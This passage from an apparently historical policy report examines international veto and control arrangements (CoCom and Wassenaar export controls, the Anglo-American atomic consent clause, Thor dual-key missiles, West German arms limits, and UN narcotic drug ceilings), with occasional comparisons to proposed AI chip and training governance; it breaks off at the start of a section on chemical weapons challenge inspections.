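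Britain had tried to limit this second veto. In 1969 the two governments agreed that Britain could export all but the most powerful computers, though not the technology to make them, and that the United States would not try to cut off essential components. The United States would also look favourably on a few machines above the CoCom limits. The conditions included assurances of peaceful use, a low risk of diversion to military use, and arrangements for verification and reporting. But the two sides interpreted the agreement very differently, according to *Swimming with the coelacanth* (2024), a history of British export controls.

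In 1970 the United States blocked the Serpukhov sale because of the American parts. Prime Minister Edward Heath raised it with President Richard Nixon that December. Heath still had no decision by March 1971, so he sent Nixon a telegram reminding him of the remark at Camp David that such a sale mattered much more to Britain's smaller economy than to America's. Nixon replied on 12 May that an arrangement "should be possible".

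Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, then told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the president had decided to authorise the British sale. He had learned that the decision was already made and, he wrote in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, "wanted to get some political credit". The United States formally lifted the CoCom restrictions on 25 June.

The public learned little about the conditions. In March, according to Hansard (1971), the record of the British parliament, the MP Tam Dalyell asked Heath whether Nixon wanted Britain to insist on on-site inspection and limits on how the computers operated. Heath said that discussions were continuing. When he announced the American change of position on 2 July, he said only that the contract's conditions would be designed to ensure that the computers were "used solely for peaceful purposes" (Hansard,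 1971). The 1969 agreement suggests that those conditions included some on-site checking.

Nixon also asked Britain to support "tight controls" on computers and technology when CoCom next reviewed its lists. The veto over one sale gave the United States influence over the rules for later sales. The Serpukhov approval took Heath a good deal of effort, and it did not give ICL a right to sell the next machine.

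### Why members stayed and what they resented

American aid was a major reason the allies joined CoCom. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe was only about $1.8 billion. The Battle Act, a US law, allowed Washington to cut off aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods, but Washington never did. The president could continue aid if stopping it would harm American security, and a CoCom exception gave him a reason to do that. The United States therefore sometimes agreed to exceptions to avoid punishing its allies.

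Aid had fallen below the value of East-West trade by 1955, but CoCom lasted almost 40 more years, partly because of American parts and re-export licences. The United States could also use its leverage in other fields. When West Germany planned to build a nuclear power station at Kaliningrad for the Soviet Union in the 1970s, the United States and Britain objected in CoCom. West Germany bought enriched uranium from the United States and feared that Washington might stop the supply. It dropped the project in 1976, officially because of a disagreement with Moscow over electricity for West Berlin.

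The allies also had their own reasons to stay. They agreed that nobody should arm the Soviet Union, and each worried about what its competitors would sell if the controls disappeared. One British official wrote that "we cannot assume that others would be as scrupulous as ourselves". Japan could use the CoCom list as a polite reason to refuse Chinese or Soviet requests for sensitive goods.

This gave the allies some leverage too, because the United States needed them to stay. In 1969, when ICL wanted to sell a computer to Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, Prime Minister Harold Wilson wanted ministers to consider exporting it even if Washington refused. Officials told British diplomats to play on American fears that a refusal would undermine CoCom. The computer was approved. Cain argues in *Computers and the Cold War* that the United States let Britain sell its slower computers to the East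 to keep Britain engaged in the committee.

Above all, the allies resented the veto because they suspected it served American business. ICL's chairman wanted to keep his Soviet negotiations secret from IBM, a rival with influence in Washington, even though the sale needed American approval. French officials complained that members blocked sales of products they could not yet make, then changed their minds once they could. Many Europeans also suspected a commercial motive in the Kaliningrad case, because the American company Westinghouse was reportedly interested in the contract.

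The evidence for these suspicions was often thin. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that some of the charges might be entirely unfounded, and by 1979 Europeans were more willing to blame slow American bureaucracy. But a veto holder that does not have to give reasons cannot easily show that its reasons are good. This would have been especially hard for the United States, whose companies competed for the same customers.

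The lists also changed slowly. Changes needed unanimity, so any member that liked the existing controls could block their relaxation. British electronics companies complained that CoCom would stop controlling integrated circuits only when they were "as common as lamps". In *Study of the COCOM System*, a memo to Nixon, Johnson (1973) reported that America's partners were "constantly seeking reductions" in the embargo. All the American agencies he consulted still thought the system had been effective.

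Nobody compensated the companies that lost sales. In 1968 a British MP asked whether the government would propose compensation for countries that accepted the restrictions. The minister, Tony Benn, replied that it would not be appropriate to reveal individual countries' positions (Hansard, 1968).

### The Toshiba and Kongsberg sale

A veto over exports works only if the exporter tells the truth about what it is selling. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union four large nine-axis milling machines for about $17 million. The machines could cut ship propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computer controls.

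CoCom members would almost certainly have blocked Toshiba Machine's sale to a shipyard in Leningrad, but they were never asked to review it. The company told the Japanese government that it was exporting a simpler, two-axis machine, which did not need CoCom's approval. CoCom learned what had happened only when an employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the sale wrote to it in 1985.

American officials said the machines helped the Soviet navy make quieter propellers, which made its submarines harder to track. How much they helped is disputed, since Soviet submarines were already getting quieter. In 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio on the steps of the Capitol in protest. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned that July, and Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year.

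In 1988 Congress imposed its own penalties in the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act. For three years the Act banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company, with some exceptions, and barred the US government from buying from them or their parent companies. CoCom could not have imposed such penalties itself, and the threat of losing the American market gave foreign companies a stronger reason to comply.

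CoCom's 16 members agreed in January 1988 to tighten enforcement and shorten the list of controlled exports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies to Tighten Export Controls*. A shorter list would give officials more time to check the most important exports. But to catch a company that lied about its product, governments needed to inspect the machines or hear from someone inside the company, not just check papers faster.

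### Wassenaar's different consensus rule

CoCom ended in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and CoCom's members no longer shared an obvious target. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996 with Russia among its founders. It now has 42 members, which do not include China.

Wassenaar's members agree on lists of weapons and sensitive technologies, but each decides for itself whether to license a particular sale. Wassenaar's founding document makes this decision the "sole responsibility" of the exporting state. Members report some of their refusals to one another. If a member approves a sale that another has recently refused, it is expected to notify the group, but it does not need permission.

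The change makes sense because Russia had joined. CoCom's members gave each other a veto because they were allies trying to keep technology from the same rivals. Neither the United States nor Russia would likely have let the other veto its arms sales.

Wassenaar still needs consensus to change its lists, so one objection can keep a technology off the common list, whereas under CoCom one objection could stop an export. Each member is then free to export the unlisted technology unless its own law restricts it. A member that wanted the technology listed can still control it at home, so the objection is not an outside veto, but the member may be reluctant to do so if companies elsewhere can take the sale.

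Russia's ability to block additions to the Wassenaar control list became a serious problem after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when Western governments wanted to control more of the technology used in quantum computers and advanced chips. Wassenaar members still agreed to some changes, mostly minor ones. Their discussions are confidential, so outsiders cannot reliably count the proposals Russia stopped.

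The allies have responded by coordinating outside Wassenaar. In September 2024 the United States imposed its own controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment, and eased exports to countries that adopted equivalent rules. In September 2025 the European Commission updated the EU's control list to include technologies that Wassenaar had not formally adopted. Although Russia can keep these technologies off the common list, it cannot stop a group of suppliers from controlling them together. However, suppliers outside the group have not promised to do the same.

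## Allied vetoes over the use and production of weapons

CoCom's members could stop one another from selling technology to their rivals. Some of these governments also held vetoes over each other's weapons. From 1943 to 1948 the United States needed British consent to use the atomic bomb, and from 1955 West Germany needed its allies' consent to build most guided missiles, large warships and strategic bombers.

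### Britain's veto over the atomic bomb

In August 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill agreed at Quebec to pool their countries' work on an atomic bomb. Under the Quebec Agreement, the two countries would never use the bomb against each other, and neither would use it against "third parties" without the other's consent. "Third parties" here meant countries outside the agreement, such as Japan.

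Each government formally had a veto, but only Britain's restricted anyone, because Britain had no bomb until 1952. The agreement set no deadline for a reply, listed no grounds for refusal and had no exit clause. Legally, Britain could have blocked an atomic attack on Japan by not replying.

The United States was paying for most of the project. In return, Churchill gave up any claim to post-war industrial or commercial benefits beyond what the president considered fair (Arneson, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*). This gave the United States something close to a veto over Britain's future civil nuclear industry.

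Very few people knew about the agreement. The treaty record in UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* shows that it took effect on the day the two leaders signed it, but the British government did not publish it until 1954. That April Churchill, prime minister again, told the Commons that he had addressed a telegram to the War Cabinet. He suggested that it might have "slipped out at some point" because people treated the project's code name, "Tube Alloys", with such respect, according to Hansard (1954). The Labour politician Herbert Morrison, a wartime minister, replied that the Cabinet Office had confirmed to him that the War Cabinet was not told of the agreement.

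### How Britain gave its consent

Roosevelt and Churchill noted in September 1944 that they might use the atomic bomb against Japan "after mature consideration". On 30 April 1945 Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson, Britain's military representative on the joint committee that ran the project, warned London that the Americans would soon need an answer. Churchill and Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British side, discussed what form Britain's consent should take, and Churchill initialled the text on 1 July.

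Wilson gave Britain's consent three days later at the Pentagon. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) record in two short paragraphs that Wilson said his government concurred and that the committee "took note". Britain attached no conditions about targets, warnings or the number of bombs, so its advance consent covered both Hiroshima and Nagasaki and would have covered further cities. The State Department's *Editor's Note* quotes President Harry Truman's later statement that the final decision on "where and when" was his. This was consistent with the agreement, because Britain had left both questions to him.

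Historians disagree about how much choice Britain really had. Hymans (2009), in *Britain and Hiroshima*, describes two older views. The official historians John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing thought that Britain was too weak to do anything but approve what the Americans wanted, and that it hoped its cooperation would lead to a post-war atomic partnership. Barton Bernstein and Martin Sherwin argued instead that Churchill wanted the bomb as leverage over the Soviet Union and was glad to see the Americans use it.

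Hymans rejects both explanations. Churchill began to talk about the bomb's effect on the Soviet Union only on 22 July, after reading the full report of the first test. Britain had consented almost three weeks earlier, so that motive cannot explain the consent. He also acted as if Britain had a say over the war with Japan, urging Truman at Potsdam that month to soften the demand for unconditional surrender. In Hymans's view, Churchill mainly wanted to bind Britain and the United States together and had not grasped how much the weapon would change.

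Other British officials had doubts. Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, went on his own initiative to the American secretary of war and suggested giving Japan 48 hours' warning. Anderson was also deeply concerned. But Churchill refused to inform the full Cabinet or the military chiefs, and when Anderson asked him to tell more people, he wrote "What can they do about it?" in the margin. Clement Attlee knew "absolutely nothing" about the bomb when he replaced Churchill as prime minister in late July, days before the Americans dropped it.

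The Americans did ask for Britain's consent, which suggests that they took the obligation seriously. Nobody knows what they would have done if Britain had refused. Hymans finds it hard to imagine Britain stopping a determined United States, and he is surely right. He thinks British officials might still have influenced how the Americans used the bomb if they had begun making their case in 1944. That seems plausible, because a government that needs consent has to consider its ally's objections. Britain wasted most of that opportunity by keeping the subject from nearly everyone who could have formed a view on it.

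### Why Britain gave the veto up

After the war Britain wanted American help to build its own reactors for making plutonium. Attlee believed that Truman had promised "full and effective cooperation" in November 1945. Truman answered that the phrase covered only basic science. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which severely restricted the sharing of nuclear information.

Britain's only strong bargaining advantage was uranium ore. Under a temporary arrangement of July 1946, Britain and the United States split new supplies equally, although Britain could not yet use its half. By late 1947 Britain held about 3,200 tons, while the American bomb programme was running short. The State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1948) record a US Atomic Energy Commission official saying that some of the Commission's operations would have had to close without a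 new deal.

American politicians also wanted to end the consent clause. When members of Congress's atomic energy committee learned of it, Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper pressed the administration to remove it. The administration opened talks in December 1947. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947), it had brought them forward to keep the dispute out of the congressional debate on aid to Europe. Britain badly needed that aid. The minutes contain no threat to withhold it, but the British negotiators almost certainly saw that the two issues were connected.

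According to *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (Lovett, 1948), the British team arrived with orders not to ship "a single pound" of the ore. Lovett, who led the American side, told them that no part of the Western world would be secure if the American bomb programme faltered. The British went home halfway through the talks to consult ministers and came back ready to agree.

On 7 January 1948 the representatives of the United States, Britain and Canada each announced that their governments intended to follow a new text. It declared all their earlier atomic agreements "null and of no effect", with four exceptions. The exceptions did not include the consent clause or the president's power over British commercial uses, so both ended, and the second change freed Britain from a restriction. The three governments put the text in the committee's minutes and called it a *modus vivendi*,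 or working arrangement. Lovett's lawyers advised that this form did not need the Senate's approval.

The United States also got all the uranium mined in the Belgian Congo for two years, and a claim on Britain's surplus if that was not enough. Britain got an exchange of information in nine areas. Lovett told Congress's atomic energy committee that even this exchange was "heavily loaded in our favor", and Arneson later acknowledged that the United States had shared less than Britain wanted.

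Britain had therefore given up its veto and most of its spare uranium for rather little. It still had something the Americans needed, but it wanted American technology, money and protection much more. That made it hard to keep a veto over American weapons, especially when Congress found the veto offensive.

In December 1950, during the Korean War, Attlee tried to recover part of what Britain had lost, after press reports that Truman was considering using the bomb in China. Truman told him that he would not consider using it without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing. *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* (Jessup, 1950) records that Truman said no, because if a man's word was no good, writing it down would not improve it. In the next day's communiqué, Truman expressed only a desire to keep the prime minister informed. American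 officials then asked Britain to delete the original promise from its minutes. The British removed it from the copy they exchanged with the Americans but kept it in their own files.

### Two keys for the Thor missiles

Britain's next veto was much narrower and much harder to ignore. Between 1958 and 1963 the Royal Air Force (RAF) operated 60 American Thor missiles from bases in eastern England. Each could carry a 1.44-megaton warhead about 1,500 miles, far enough to reach the Soviet Union. American law required the warheads to stay in American custody. The Labour opposition was attacking the British government for having too little control over American nuclear forces in Britain.

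The agreement of 22 February 1958 made any launch "a matter for joint decision by the two governments". Macmillan, by then prime minister, had rewritten that passage six days earlier, and he also removed a provision that would have kept the agreement in force indefinitely. Twigge and Scott (2000), in *The Other Other Missiles of October*, describe how a pair of keys put the joint decision into practice:

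- An RAF officer turned the British key, which started the launch sequence.
- An American officer turned a separate key, which armed the warhead.

Each officer took orders only from his own side. The prime minister's coded order would come through RAF Bomber Command and the president's through the US Air Force, according to Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*. The missile could not launch until the American had turned his key. Macmillan told Parliament in 1957 that the Americans would have "negative control", meaning they could prevent a launch but not order one.

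Britain could also veto American use of the weapons. Under the Quebec Agreement, a president could have ignored Britain's veto and argued about it later, but with Thor he would have needed a British officer to start the missile. Designers of AI chips that require several parties' cryptographic approval want to make vetoes similarly hard to ignore.

But the keys controlled only the 60 Thor missiles. The British key could not stop the United States from firing a missile based elsewhere or sending a bomber from Nebraska, and the American key could not stop Britain from using its own bombs. Neither government could recall a missile after launch. The veto over Thor therefore did little to keep Britain out of a nuclear war it had not chosen.

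The keys were also less secure than they sounded. In 1960 an RAF officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway. Engineers fixed the fault on all the missiles, but one former launch officer recalled that finding ways round the dual-key system was "a game we all played". The Thors never had the coded electronic locks that the United States later fitted to other weapons. Twigge and Scott think a British crew could just possibly have armed a missile without the American officer. They consider it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British, since only one American took part in each launch.

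The need to launch quickly weakened the American veto further. The original plan was to store the warheads apart from the missiles, so the United States would have had physical custody as well as a key. But with the warheads at the American base at Lakenheath, the missiles would have taken 57 hours to get ready, and British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy attack. In May 1960 the two sides decided to keep the warheads on the missiles, which cut the time to 15 minutes. The US secretary of state was warned that a firing key was now "the only real control" the Americans had. Governments that want a veto over a fast system will probably face the same pressure to remove whatever slows it down.

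A joint decision also requires that both governments can be reached. Sir Kenneth Cross, the head of Bomber Command, said that during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 he repeatedly tried to contact the Air Ministry and got no response, but his deputy, Stewart Menaul, remembered continuous communication. If Cross was right, the British half of the system depended heavily on one officer's judgement during the crisis.

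Neither side ever used its veto over Thor. Britain had decided that July to retire the missiles, which were expensive and vulnerable to a first strike. The last one left service in August 1963, which ended both vetoes.

### West Germany's arms limits

Allied vetoes over production can work more slowly than vetoes over use, because a warship takes years to build. The most elaborate example grew out of a dispute over whether West Germany should have an army. The United States wanted German troops to help defend Western Europe, and France feared them. A plan for a common European army would have settled the dispute, but the French National Assembly rejected it in August 1954. That October, the Western governments signed the Paris Agreements, which let West Germany join NATO with national forces while limiting the weapons it could manufacture.

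The limits were part of the revised Brussels Treaty, which created the Western European Union (WEU) of Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Under the treaty's third protocol, West Germany promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. The protocol had no procedure for lifting this ban, so it was a renunciation, like the UAE's promise not to enrich uranium. The ban did not cover weapons made elsewhere, and in 1957 and 1958 West Germany discussed joint nuclear work with France and Italy, until Charles de Gaulle returned to power and ended it.

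West Germany also accepted a list of conventional arms that it could not make without its allies' approval:

- long-range missiles and guided missiles, except short-range ones for air defence
- influence mines, which a passing ship can set off without touching them
- warships of more than 3,000 tons, submarines of more than 350 tons, and nuclear-powered ships
- bombers for strategic purposes

To change the list, West Germany had to make a request, NATO's supreme commander in Europe had to recommend the change on military grounds, and the WEU Council had to approve it by a two-thirds majority. The Council had seven members, so West Germany needed four votes besides its own. Blocking a change took three votes, so France could not do it alone.

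The supreme commander could keep a limit in place by making no recommendation, because the Council then had nothing to vote on. He has always been an American officer, so the United States had considerable influence over West German arms production without belonging to the WEU. He also had a reason to recommend relaxing the limits, because West German forces would fight under his command and he wanted them well equipped.

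The fourth protocol set up an Agency for the Control of Armaments in Paris. It examined budgets and production figures, inspected factories and depots, and reported to the WEU Council. It also checked the arms stocks of the other members on the European mainland, which made the system look less like a punishment of West Germany. Britain's home territory was exempt.

The agency had less power in practice than its mandate gave it. The members signed a convention in 1957 to protect private companies during inspections, but France never ratified it. The agency therefore needed a company's agreement before it could inspect a private factory, and had to arrange visits weeks ahead. France also kept the agency away from its nuclear weapons. Confidence that West Germany was keeping its promises probably came mostly from its dependence on NATO and the allied troops stationed on its soil.

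### How the limits ended

The WEU Council repeatedly eased the limits. In 1958 it allowed West Germany to make short-range anti-tank missiles, and in 1961 it allowed eight destroyers of up to 6,000 tons. It raised the submarine limit to 450 tons in 1962, permitted some submarines of up to 1,000 tons in 1963, and raised the general submarine limit to 1,800 tons in 1973. It deleted the remaining naval limits in July 1980. In June 1984 it deleted the last restrictions on conventional arms, which covered long-range missiles and strategic bombers.

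By then the limits had lasted almost 30 years, six times as long as Britain's veto over the bomb. The procedure for changing them helps to explain why. When the West German navy wanted a larger submarine, it could ask for one without reopening the whole settlement, and its allies could agree without giving up their say over missiles. The Quebec Agreement had no option between full consent and no consent, and when one side found the veto intolerable, the two governments scrapped it.

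The two cases also differed in the strength of the state being bound, as well as in procedure. West Germany was the weaker party when it accepted its limits, while the United States, bound by the Quebec Agreement, was far stronger than Britain. A strong state under a veto has less reason to wait for a committee. West Germany also grew more powerful and more trusted over those decades, and its allies increasingly wanted the weapons it could build. The procedure let the allies respond to these changes in an orderly way, but it probably would not have saved the limits if West Germany had decided to defy them.

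The ban on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons remained in place. Germany reaffirmed it in the 1990 treaty that settled the terms of reunification, and also renounced possession and control of such weapons.

### What West Germany got in return

West Germany received most of its reward at the start. On 5 May 1955 the United States, Britain and France ended their occupation, although they kept their rights over Berlin and Germany as a whole. Within days West Germany joined NATO, whose members committed to defend it. It could also raise its own army, ten years after the Allies had abolished the previous German army.

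It also got a share in a veto over the withdrawal of British forces. Under the second protocol, Britain promised to keep four divisions and a tactical air force, or forces of equivalent strength, on the European mainland, and not to withdraw them against the wishes of a majority of the treaty's members. This mattered a great deal to France, which did not want to be left alone with a rearmed Germany. The promise had an exception for an "acute overseas emergency", and Britain could ask NATO to review the commitment if the cost strained its finances too much.

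## International ceilings on narcotic drugs

In the arrangements described so far, governments held the vetoes, and each had its own exporters or armed forces to consider. For medical narcotics such as morphine, states gave much of the power to a committee of 13 experts, the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB). Under the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961*, amended in 1972, each country has a yearly limit on how much of each drug it may make and import. If a country imports too much, the Board can halt sales to it for the rest of the year.

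### How a country gets its limit

Every year each government estimates, for each drug, how much its patients and researchers will use, how much its factories will turn into other drugs, and how much it wants in stock on 31 December. The country's total is the sum of these amounts, adjusted for the stock it already has. The Board examines the estimates, may ask for more information, and confirms them "as expeditiously as possible", with no fixed deadline. Confirmed estimates have "legal value" and set the maximum a state may acquire, according to INCB's *Narcotic Drugs* (2024).

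The Board has only modest power at this stage, because it can amend an estimate only with the government's consent. If the two disagree, the Board may publish its own figure, but Article 12 does not specify which figure then governs trade. A government can also raise its total during the year by sending a supplementary estimate with an explanation. The Board cannot question what a government needs for "special purposes", so a government does not have to explain, for example, its military medical reserves.

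If a government sends no estimate, the Board sets one itself, with that government's help where possible. The government loses its say over the figure, but its hospitals can still obtain the drugs. In 2024 the Board approved over 3,800 estimates and set 380 itself, according to IDPC's *The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) report for 2024* (2025).

A different body, the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs, decides which drugs the limits cover. Its members are states, and it acts on the advice of the World Health Organization (WHO). A country that objects has 90 days to ask the UN's Economic and Social Council for a review, but the decision stays in force in the meantime.

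### A country that imports too much

Suppose country C neither makes nor exports morphine. It expects its hospitals to use 100 kg next year. It has 20 kg in stock and wants 30 kg by the end of the year, so its total is 110 kg.

By the end of September, exporter D has sold C 60 kg and exporter E has sold it 65 kg. Neither may knowingly allow an export that takes C over its total of 110 kg, but each sale is well below that, and neither exporter may know about the other's. The Board can add the two sales together because governments have to report their imports and exports within a month of the end of each quarter. In early November it finds that C has received 125 kg, 15 kg over its total.

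The Board may now notify the exporting states. Once they receive the notice, parties to the convention may not authorise any more morphine exports to C that year unless one of two exceptions applies.

C can resume imports by sending a supplementary estimate, which has to cover the 15 kg it has already over-imported plus whatever else it needs. If its hospitals have treated more patients than expected and need another 20 kg before January, C asks for 35 kg. Its total rises to 145 kg, and D and E can sell it the remaining 20 kg. As Article 21 is worded, exports can resume once C sends the estimate, although the Board still examines it before confirming it. In the late 1980s the Board issued updated totals every month, as in INCB's *Supplement No. 2 to Narcotic Drugs Estimated World Requirements for 1989* (1989).

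The other exception allows an export that the exporting government considers essential for treating the sick. In an emergency, C therefore needs to persuade only one exporting government and does not have to wait for the Board.

If C's hospitals use exactly 100 kg and C asks for nothing more, it ends the year with 45 kg in stock instead of 30. Suppose it again expects to use 100 kg and wants 30 kg in stock. The Board deducts the 15 kg excess from the next year's total, which leaves 85 kg.

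A halt to exports hurts a country like C much more than one that makes its own morphine. The Board can deduct a manufacturing country's excess from its next total, but it cannot close the country's factories. If a country's failures seriously endanger the convention's aims, the Board can recommend that other parties stop their drug trade with it. This takes a two-thirds majority of the whole Board, or nine members, so five members can block it. The country can take the matter to the Economic and Social Council. Other states do not have to follow the recommendation, whereas the notice to exporters is binding, so the notice is the Board's real outside veto.

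### From the 1931 convention to the Board

The limits go back to a 1931 League of Nations convention, which aimed to limit manufacture on the basis of "the world's legitimate requirements for medical and scientific purposes", according to a bulletin republished by the UN drugs office, UNODC (1958). One international body, the Drug Supervisory Body, reviewed governments' estimates. Another, the Permanent Central Opium Board, used them to calculate how much of each drug each country could make and import, according to UNODC's *World totals of estimates from 1957 to 1962* (1963). The Supervisory Body already set figures for governments that sent none, and UNODC's *Estimated world requirements of narcotic drugs in 1964* shows that it did so for 13 countries and 5 territories that year.

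The League's treaties relied on the principle of "indirect control", which the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* describes in its legal history. National governments dealt with the companies and individuals who handled drugs, and international bodies dealt with the governments. The 1961 convention kept this division. Seventy-three states negotiated it, partly to replace the earlier treaties and reduce the number of international bodies. The convention gave the new Board the work on both estimates and limits.

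### Buyers outside the convention

The Single Convention can restrict the imports of a state that has not joined it, because it binds the exporting countries. Parties may not knowingly allow exports to "any country or territory" above its total. The Board asks governments outside the convention for estimates and sets totals for those that do not reply. The UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026) attributes the system's effectiveness to this universal reach.

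A country that leaves the convention escapes the legal limit on what it makes at home, but its suppliers still have to respect its total. (Caps on the number of AI chips a country may buy can work through sellers in the same way.) The method depends on nearly all the important exporters joining. A country outside the convention that grew its own poppies and refined its own morphine could ignore the Board, and so could its customers.

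The convention also restricts imports of opium. A party that wants to start exporting more than five tons a year needs approval from the Economic and Social Council, and other parties may not import its opium without that approval. Countries that had exported opium in the ten years before 1961 could continue. The stated purpose was to prevent overproduction, but the rule also protected existing suppliers from new competition.

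### Why experts hold the veto

The Economic and Social Council elects the Board's members for five-year terms. It chooses three from a list drawn up by WHO and ten from government nominees. Members serve in a personal capacity and may not hold any position that would impair their impartiality.

America's allies in CoCom suspected it of commercial motives, which suggests why states would prefer this arrangement to giving one another a veto. If countries with large drug industries could veto morphine sales, their competitors would suspect them of the same motives, and a refusal could leave patients in pain. Governments would probably also be less willing to send regular figures on their stocks and factories to a rival.

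The question is also one that experts can help to answer. Doctors can work out roughly how much morphine a country's hospitals need, whereas no panel of experts could have settled how large West Germany's submarines should be. (Limits on training size in draft AI treaties fall somewhere in between.)

States probably accept the Board more because they gave up little than because it is independent. The Board cannot cut an estimate without the government's consent, and a government can ask for more at any time. States might have been much more reluctant to let the Board's 13 experts decide how much medicine they could have.

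Recent disputes in the Commission on Narcotic Drugs illustrate what might have happened if governments had kept the job of reviewing estimates for themselves. The Commission's members have increasingly disagreed over the non-medical use of cannabis and over measures to reduce the harm from drug use, according to the Board's annual report (INCB, 2026). In 2024 the Commission adopted resolutions by vote for the first time, and in 2025 members requested votes on every draft resolution. If the Commission also had to approve each country's morphine estimate, those disputes could easily affect hospital supplies.

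### Has the system prevented diversion?

The Board's main claim to success is that few legally made drugs end up on the illegal market. The UN Information Service describes this diversion as "very low", and says that diversion of psychotropic substances, which a separate 1971 convention covers, has "virtually stopped".

This is the system's own assessment, but it is plausible. Each international shipment needs an import certificate from the buyer's government and an export authorisation from the seller's. The buyer's government then returns the authorisation to the seller's government, noting how much arrived. To lie about a shipment the way Toshiba Machine did, a drug exporter would also need false papers from the importing country or a corrupt official there.

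Low diversion is much weaker evidence that the system has reduced drug abuse. Criminal groups can make synthetic drugs from chemicals that also have legitimate uses, and the estimates sent to the Board do not cover this production. In March 2025 governments stopped a shipment of three tons of a fentanyl ingredient, enough to make an estimated 1.4 to 3.3 tons of the drug. The ceilings on finished medicines would not have stopped it. Governments used another of the Board's systems, which gives advance notice of chemical exports.

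The ceilings also offer little protection against overprescribing. If doctors in a rich country prescribe too many opioids, its government can submit a higher estimate to match, and the country's limit will rise.

### The shortage of morphine

The convention is also supposed to ensure that patients get the drugs they need, but the results are poor. INCB reports that consumption of morphine and similar painkillers remains heavily concentrated in North America and Europe, although the world has enough raw materials. Many countries still tell INCB that they have trouble obtaining medicines that contain morphine.

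High-income countries account for 68 per cent of medical opioid consumption and lower-middle-income countries for 7 per cent, according to figures cited in *Opioid‐Related Challenges Faced by Palliative Healthcare Providers*. Bangladesh uses 0.05 mg of morphine per person a year, or one 10 mg dose for every 200 people. Morphine was available in 28 African countries (52 per cent), according to the *Comprehensive scoping review of palliative care development in Africa*, and half of those had irregular supplies.

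*Towards opioid access without excess* recounts that in 2017 the Lancet Commission on palliative care and pain relief, a group convened by the medical journal, treated unequal access to opioids as a moral travesty.

### Ceilings, national rules, or price and training

The International Drug Policy Consortium, a network that campaigns for drug policy reform, describes poor access to morphine as "a longstanding failure of the UN drug control regime" in *INCB recommends increased morphine production for palliative care* (2025). The ceilings could contribute to poor access. If a health ministry bases its estimate on last year's consumption, and morphine was short last year, the estimate will be too low. Exporters are not allowed to knowingly sell the country more than the estimate.

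INCB accepts part of this. It suggests that the gap may result from estimates that do not reflect medical needs, and also mentions humanitarian emergencies, but it sees better estimates as the remedy. According to INCB's *Guide on estimating requirements for substances under international control* (2012), learning to make good estimates leads to better supply. The guide also says that countries that can make good estimates are usually the ones that can improve availability. But a competent health ministry could be the reason for both, so it is hard to tell whether the estimates help.

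The ceiling is probably not what stops most poor countries from buying morphine, because a government that reaches its ceiling can raise it within the year. It would help to know how often poor countries come close to their ceilings. If most import far less than they are allowed, something else must be limiting their purchases.

India's experience is strong evidence that national rules matter. India adopted a strict narcotics law in 1985, and medical use of morphine fell by 97 per cent, according to *The Lancet Commission on prostate cancer*. The estimates system had covered India for decades by then, so it cannot explain the fall. Several African countries also restrict morphine more than the ceilings require. Sudan reserves opioids for cancer patients, and doctors in Ethiopia and Tanzania need special permission to prescribe them.

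The convention is still partly responsible for this kind of caution. It obliges governments to license the drug trade, require prescriptions and punish offences, and it expressly allows them to be stricter. It sets a maximum for each country but no minimum. The Board can recommend an embargo against a country that fails to carry out the convention, but an embargo would make no sense against one whose patients already have too little morphine.

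Sources agree less about the role of money. *The Lancet Commission on prostate cancer* attributes the shortage in many poorer countries to regulation more often than to cost. *Towards opioid access without excess* puts more weight on the market, arguing that drug companies limit production because they worry about liability and make little profit from morphine, which is cheap and off patent. Both could be right, since a drug can be cheap per dose but hard to buy if few companies want to sell it. *How do global policy frameworks address the ethics of pain management?* reports that many health workers learn little about opioids and fear prescribing them, and that hospitals in poorer countries may lack the money to run pain services.

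The experience of Uganda and Rwanda suggests that governments can do a lot to improve access to morphine without any change to the international rules. Both countries produce oral morphine domestically and let nurses prescribe it. It has reached primary care in Rwanda and villages in Uganda, while in much of Africa patients can get it only in hospitals and large cities. National rules and weak health services therefore seem to explain more of the shortage than the ceilings do. The ceilings probably do most harm where a ministry has too few staff to estimate how much patients need.

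## Inspections that a state cannot refuse

The narcotics Board works mainly from figures that governments send it, but the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets its members demand inspections. If one member suspects another of making or hiding chemical weapons, it can have international inspectors visit any site in that country with as little as 12 hours' notice. The suspected country has no right to refuse. Each of the convention's 193 members can therefore veto another member's decision to keep inspectors out of a suspected site.

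The accusing state sends its request for a "challenge inspection" to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The inspection goes ahead unless the OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, votes to cancel it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is not in force, would give a similar role to a council of 51 states, but that council would have to vote to approve an inspection before it could go ahead.

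### Who can stop an inspection

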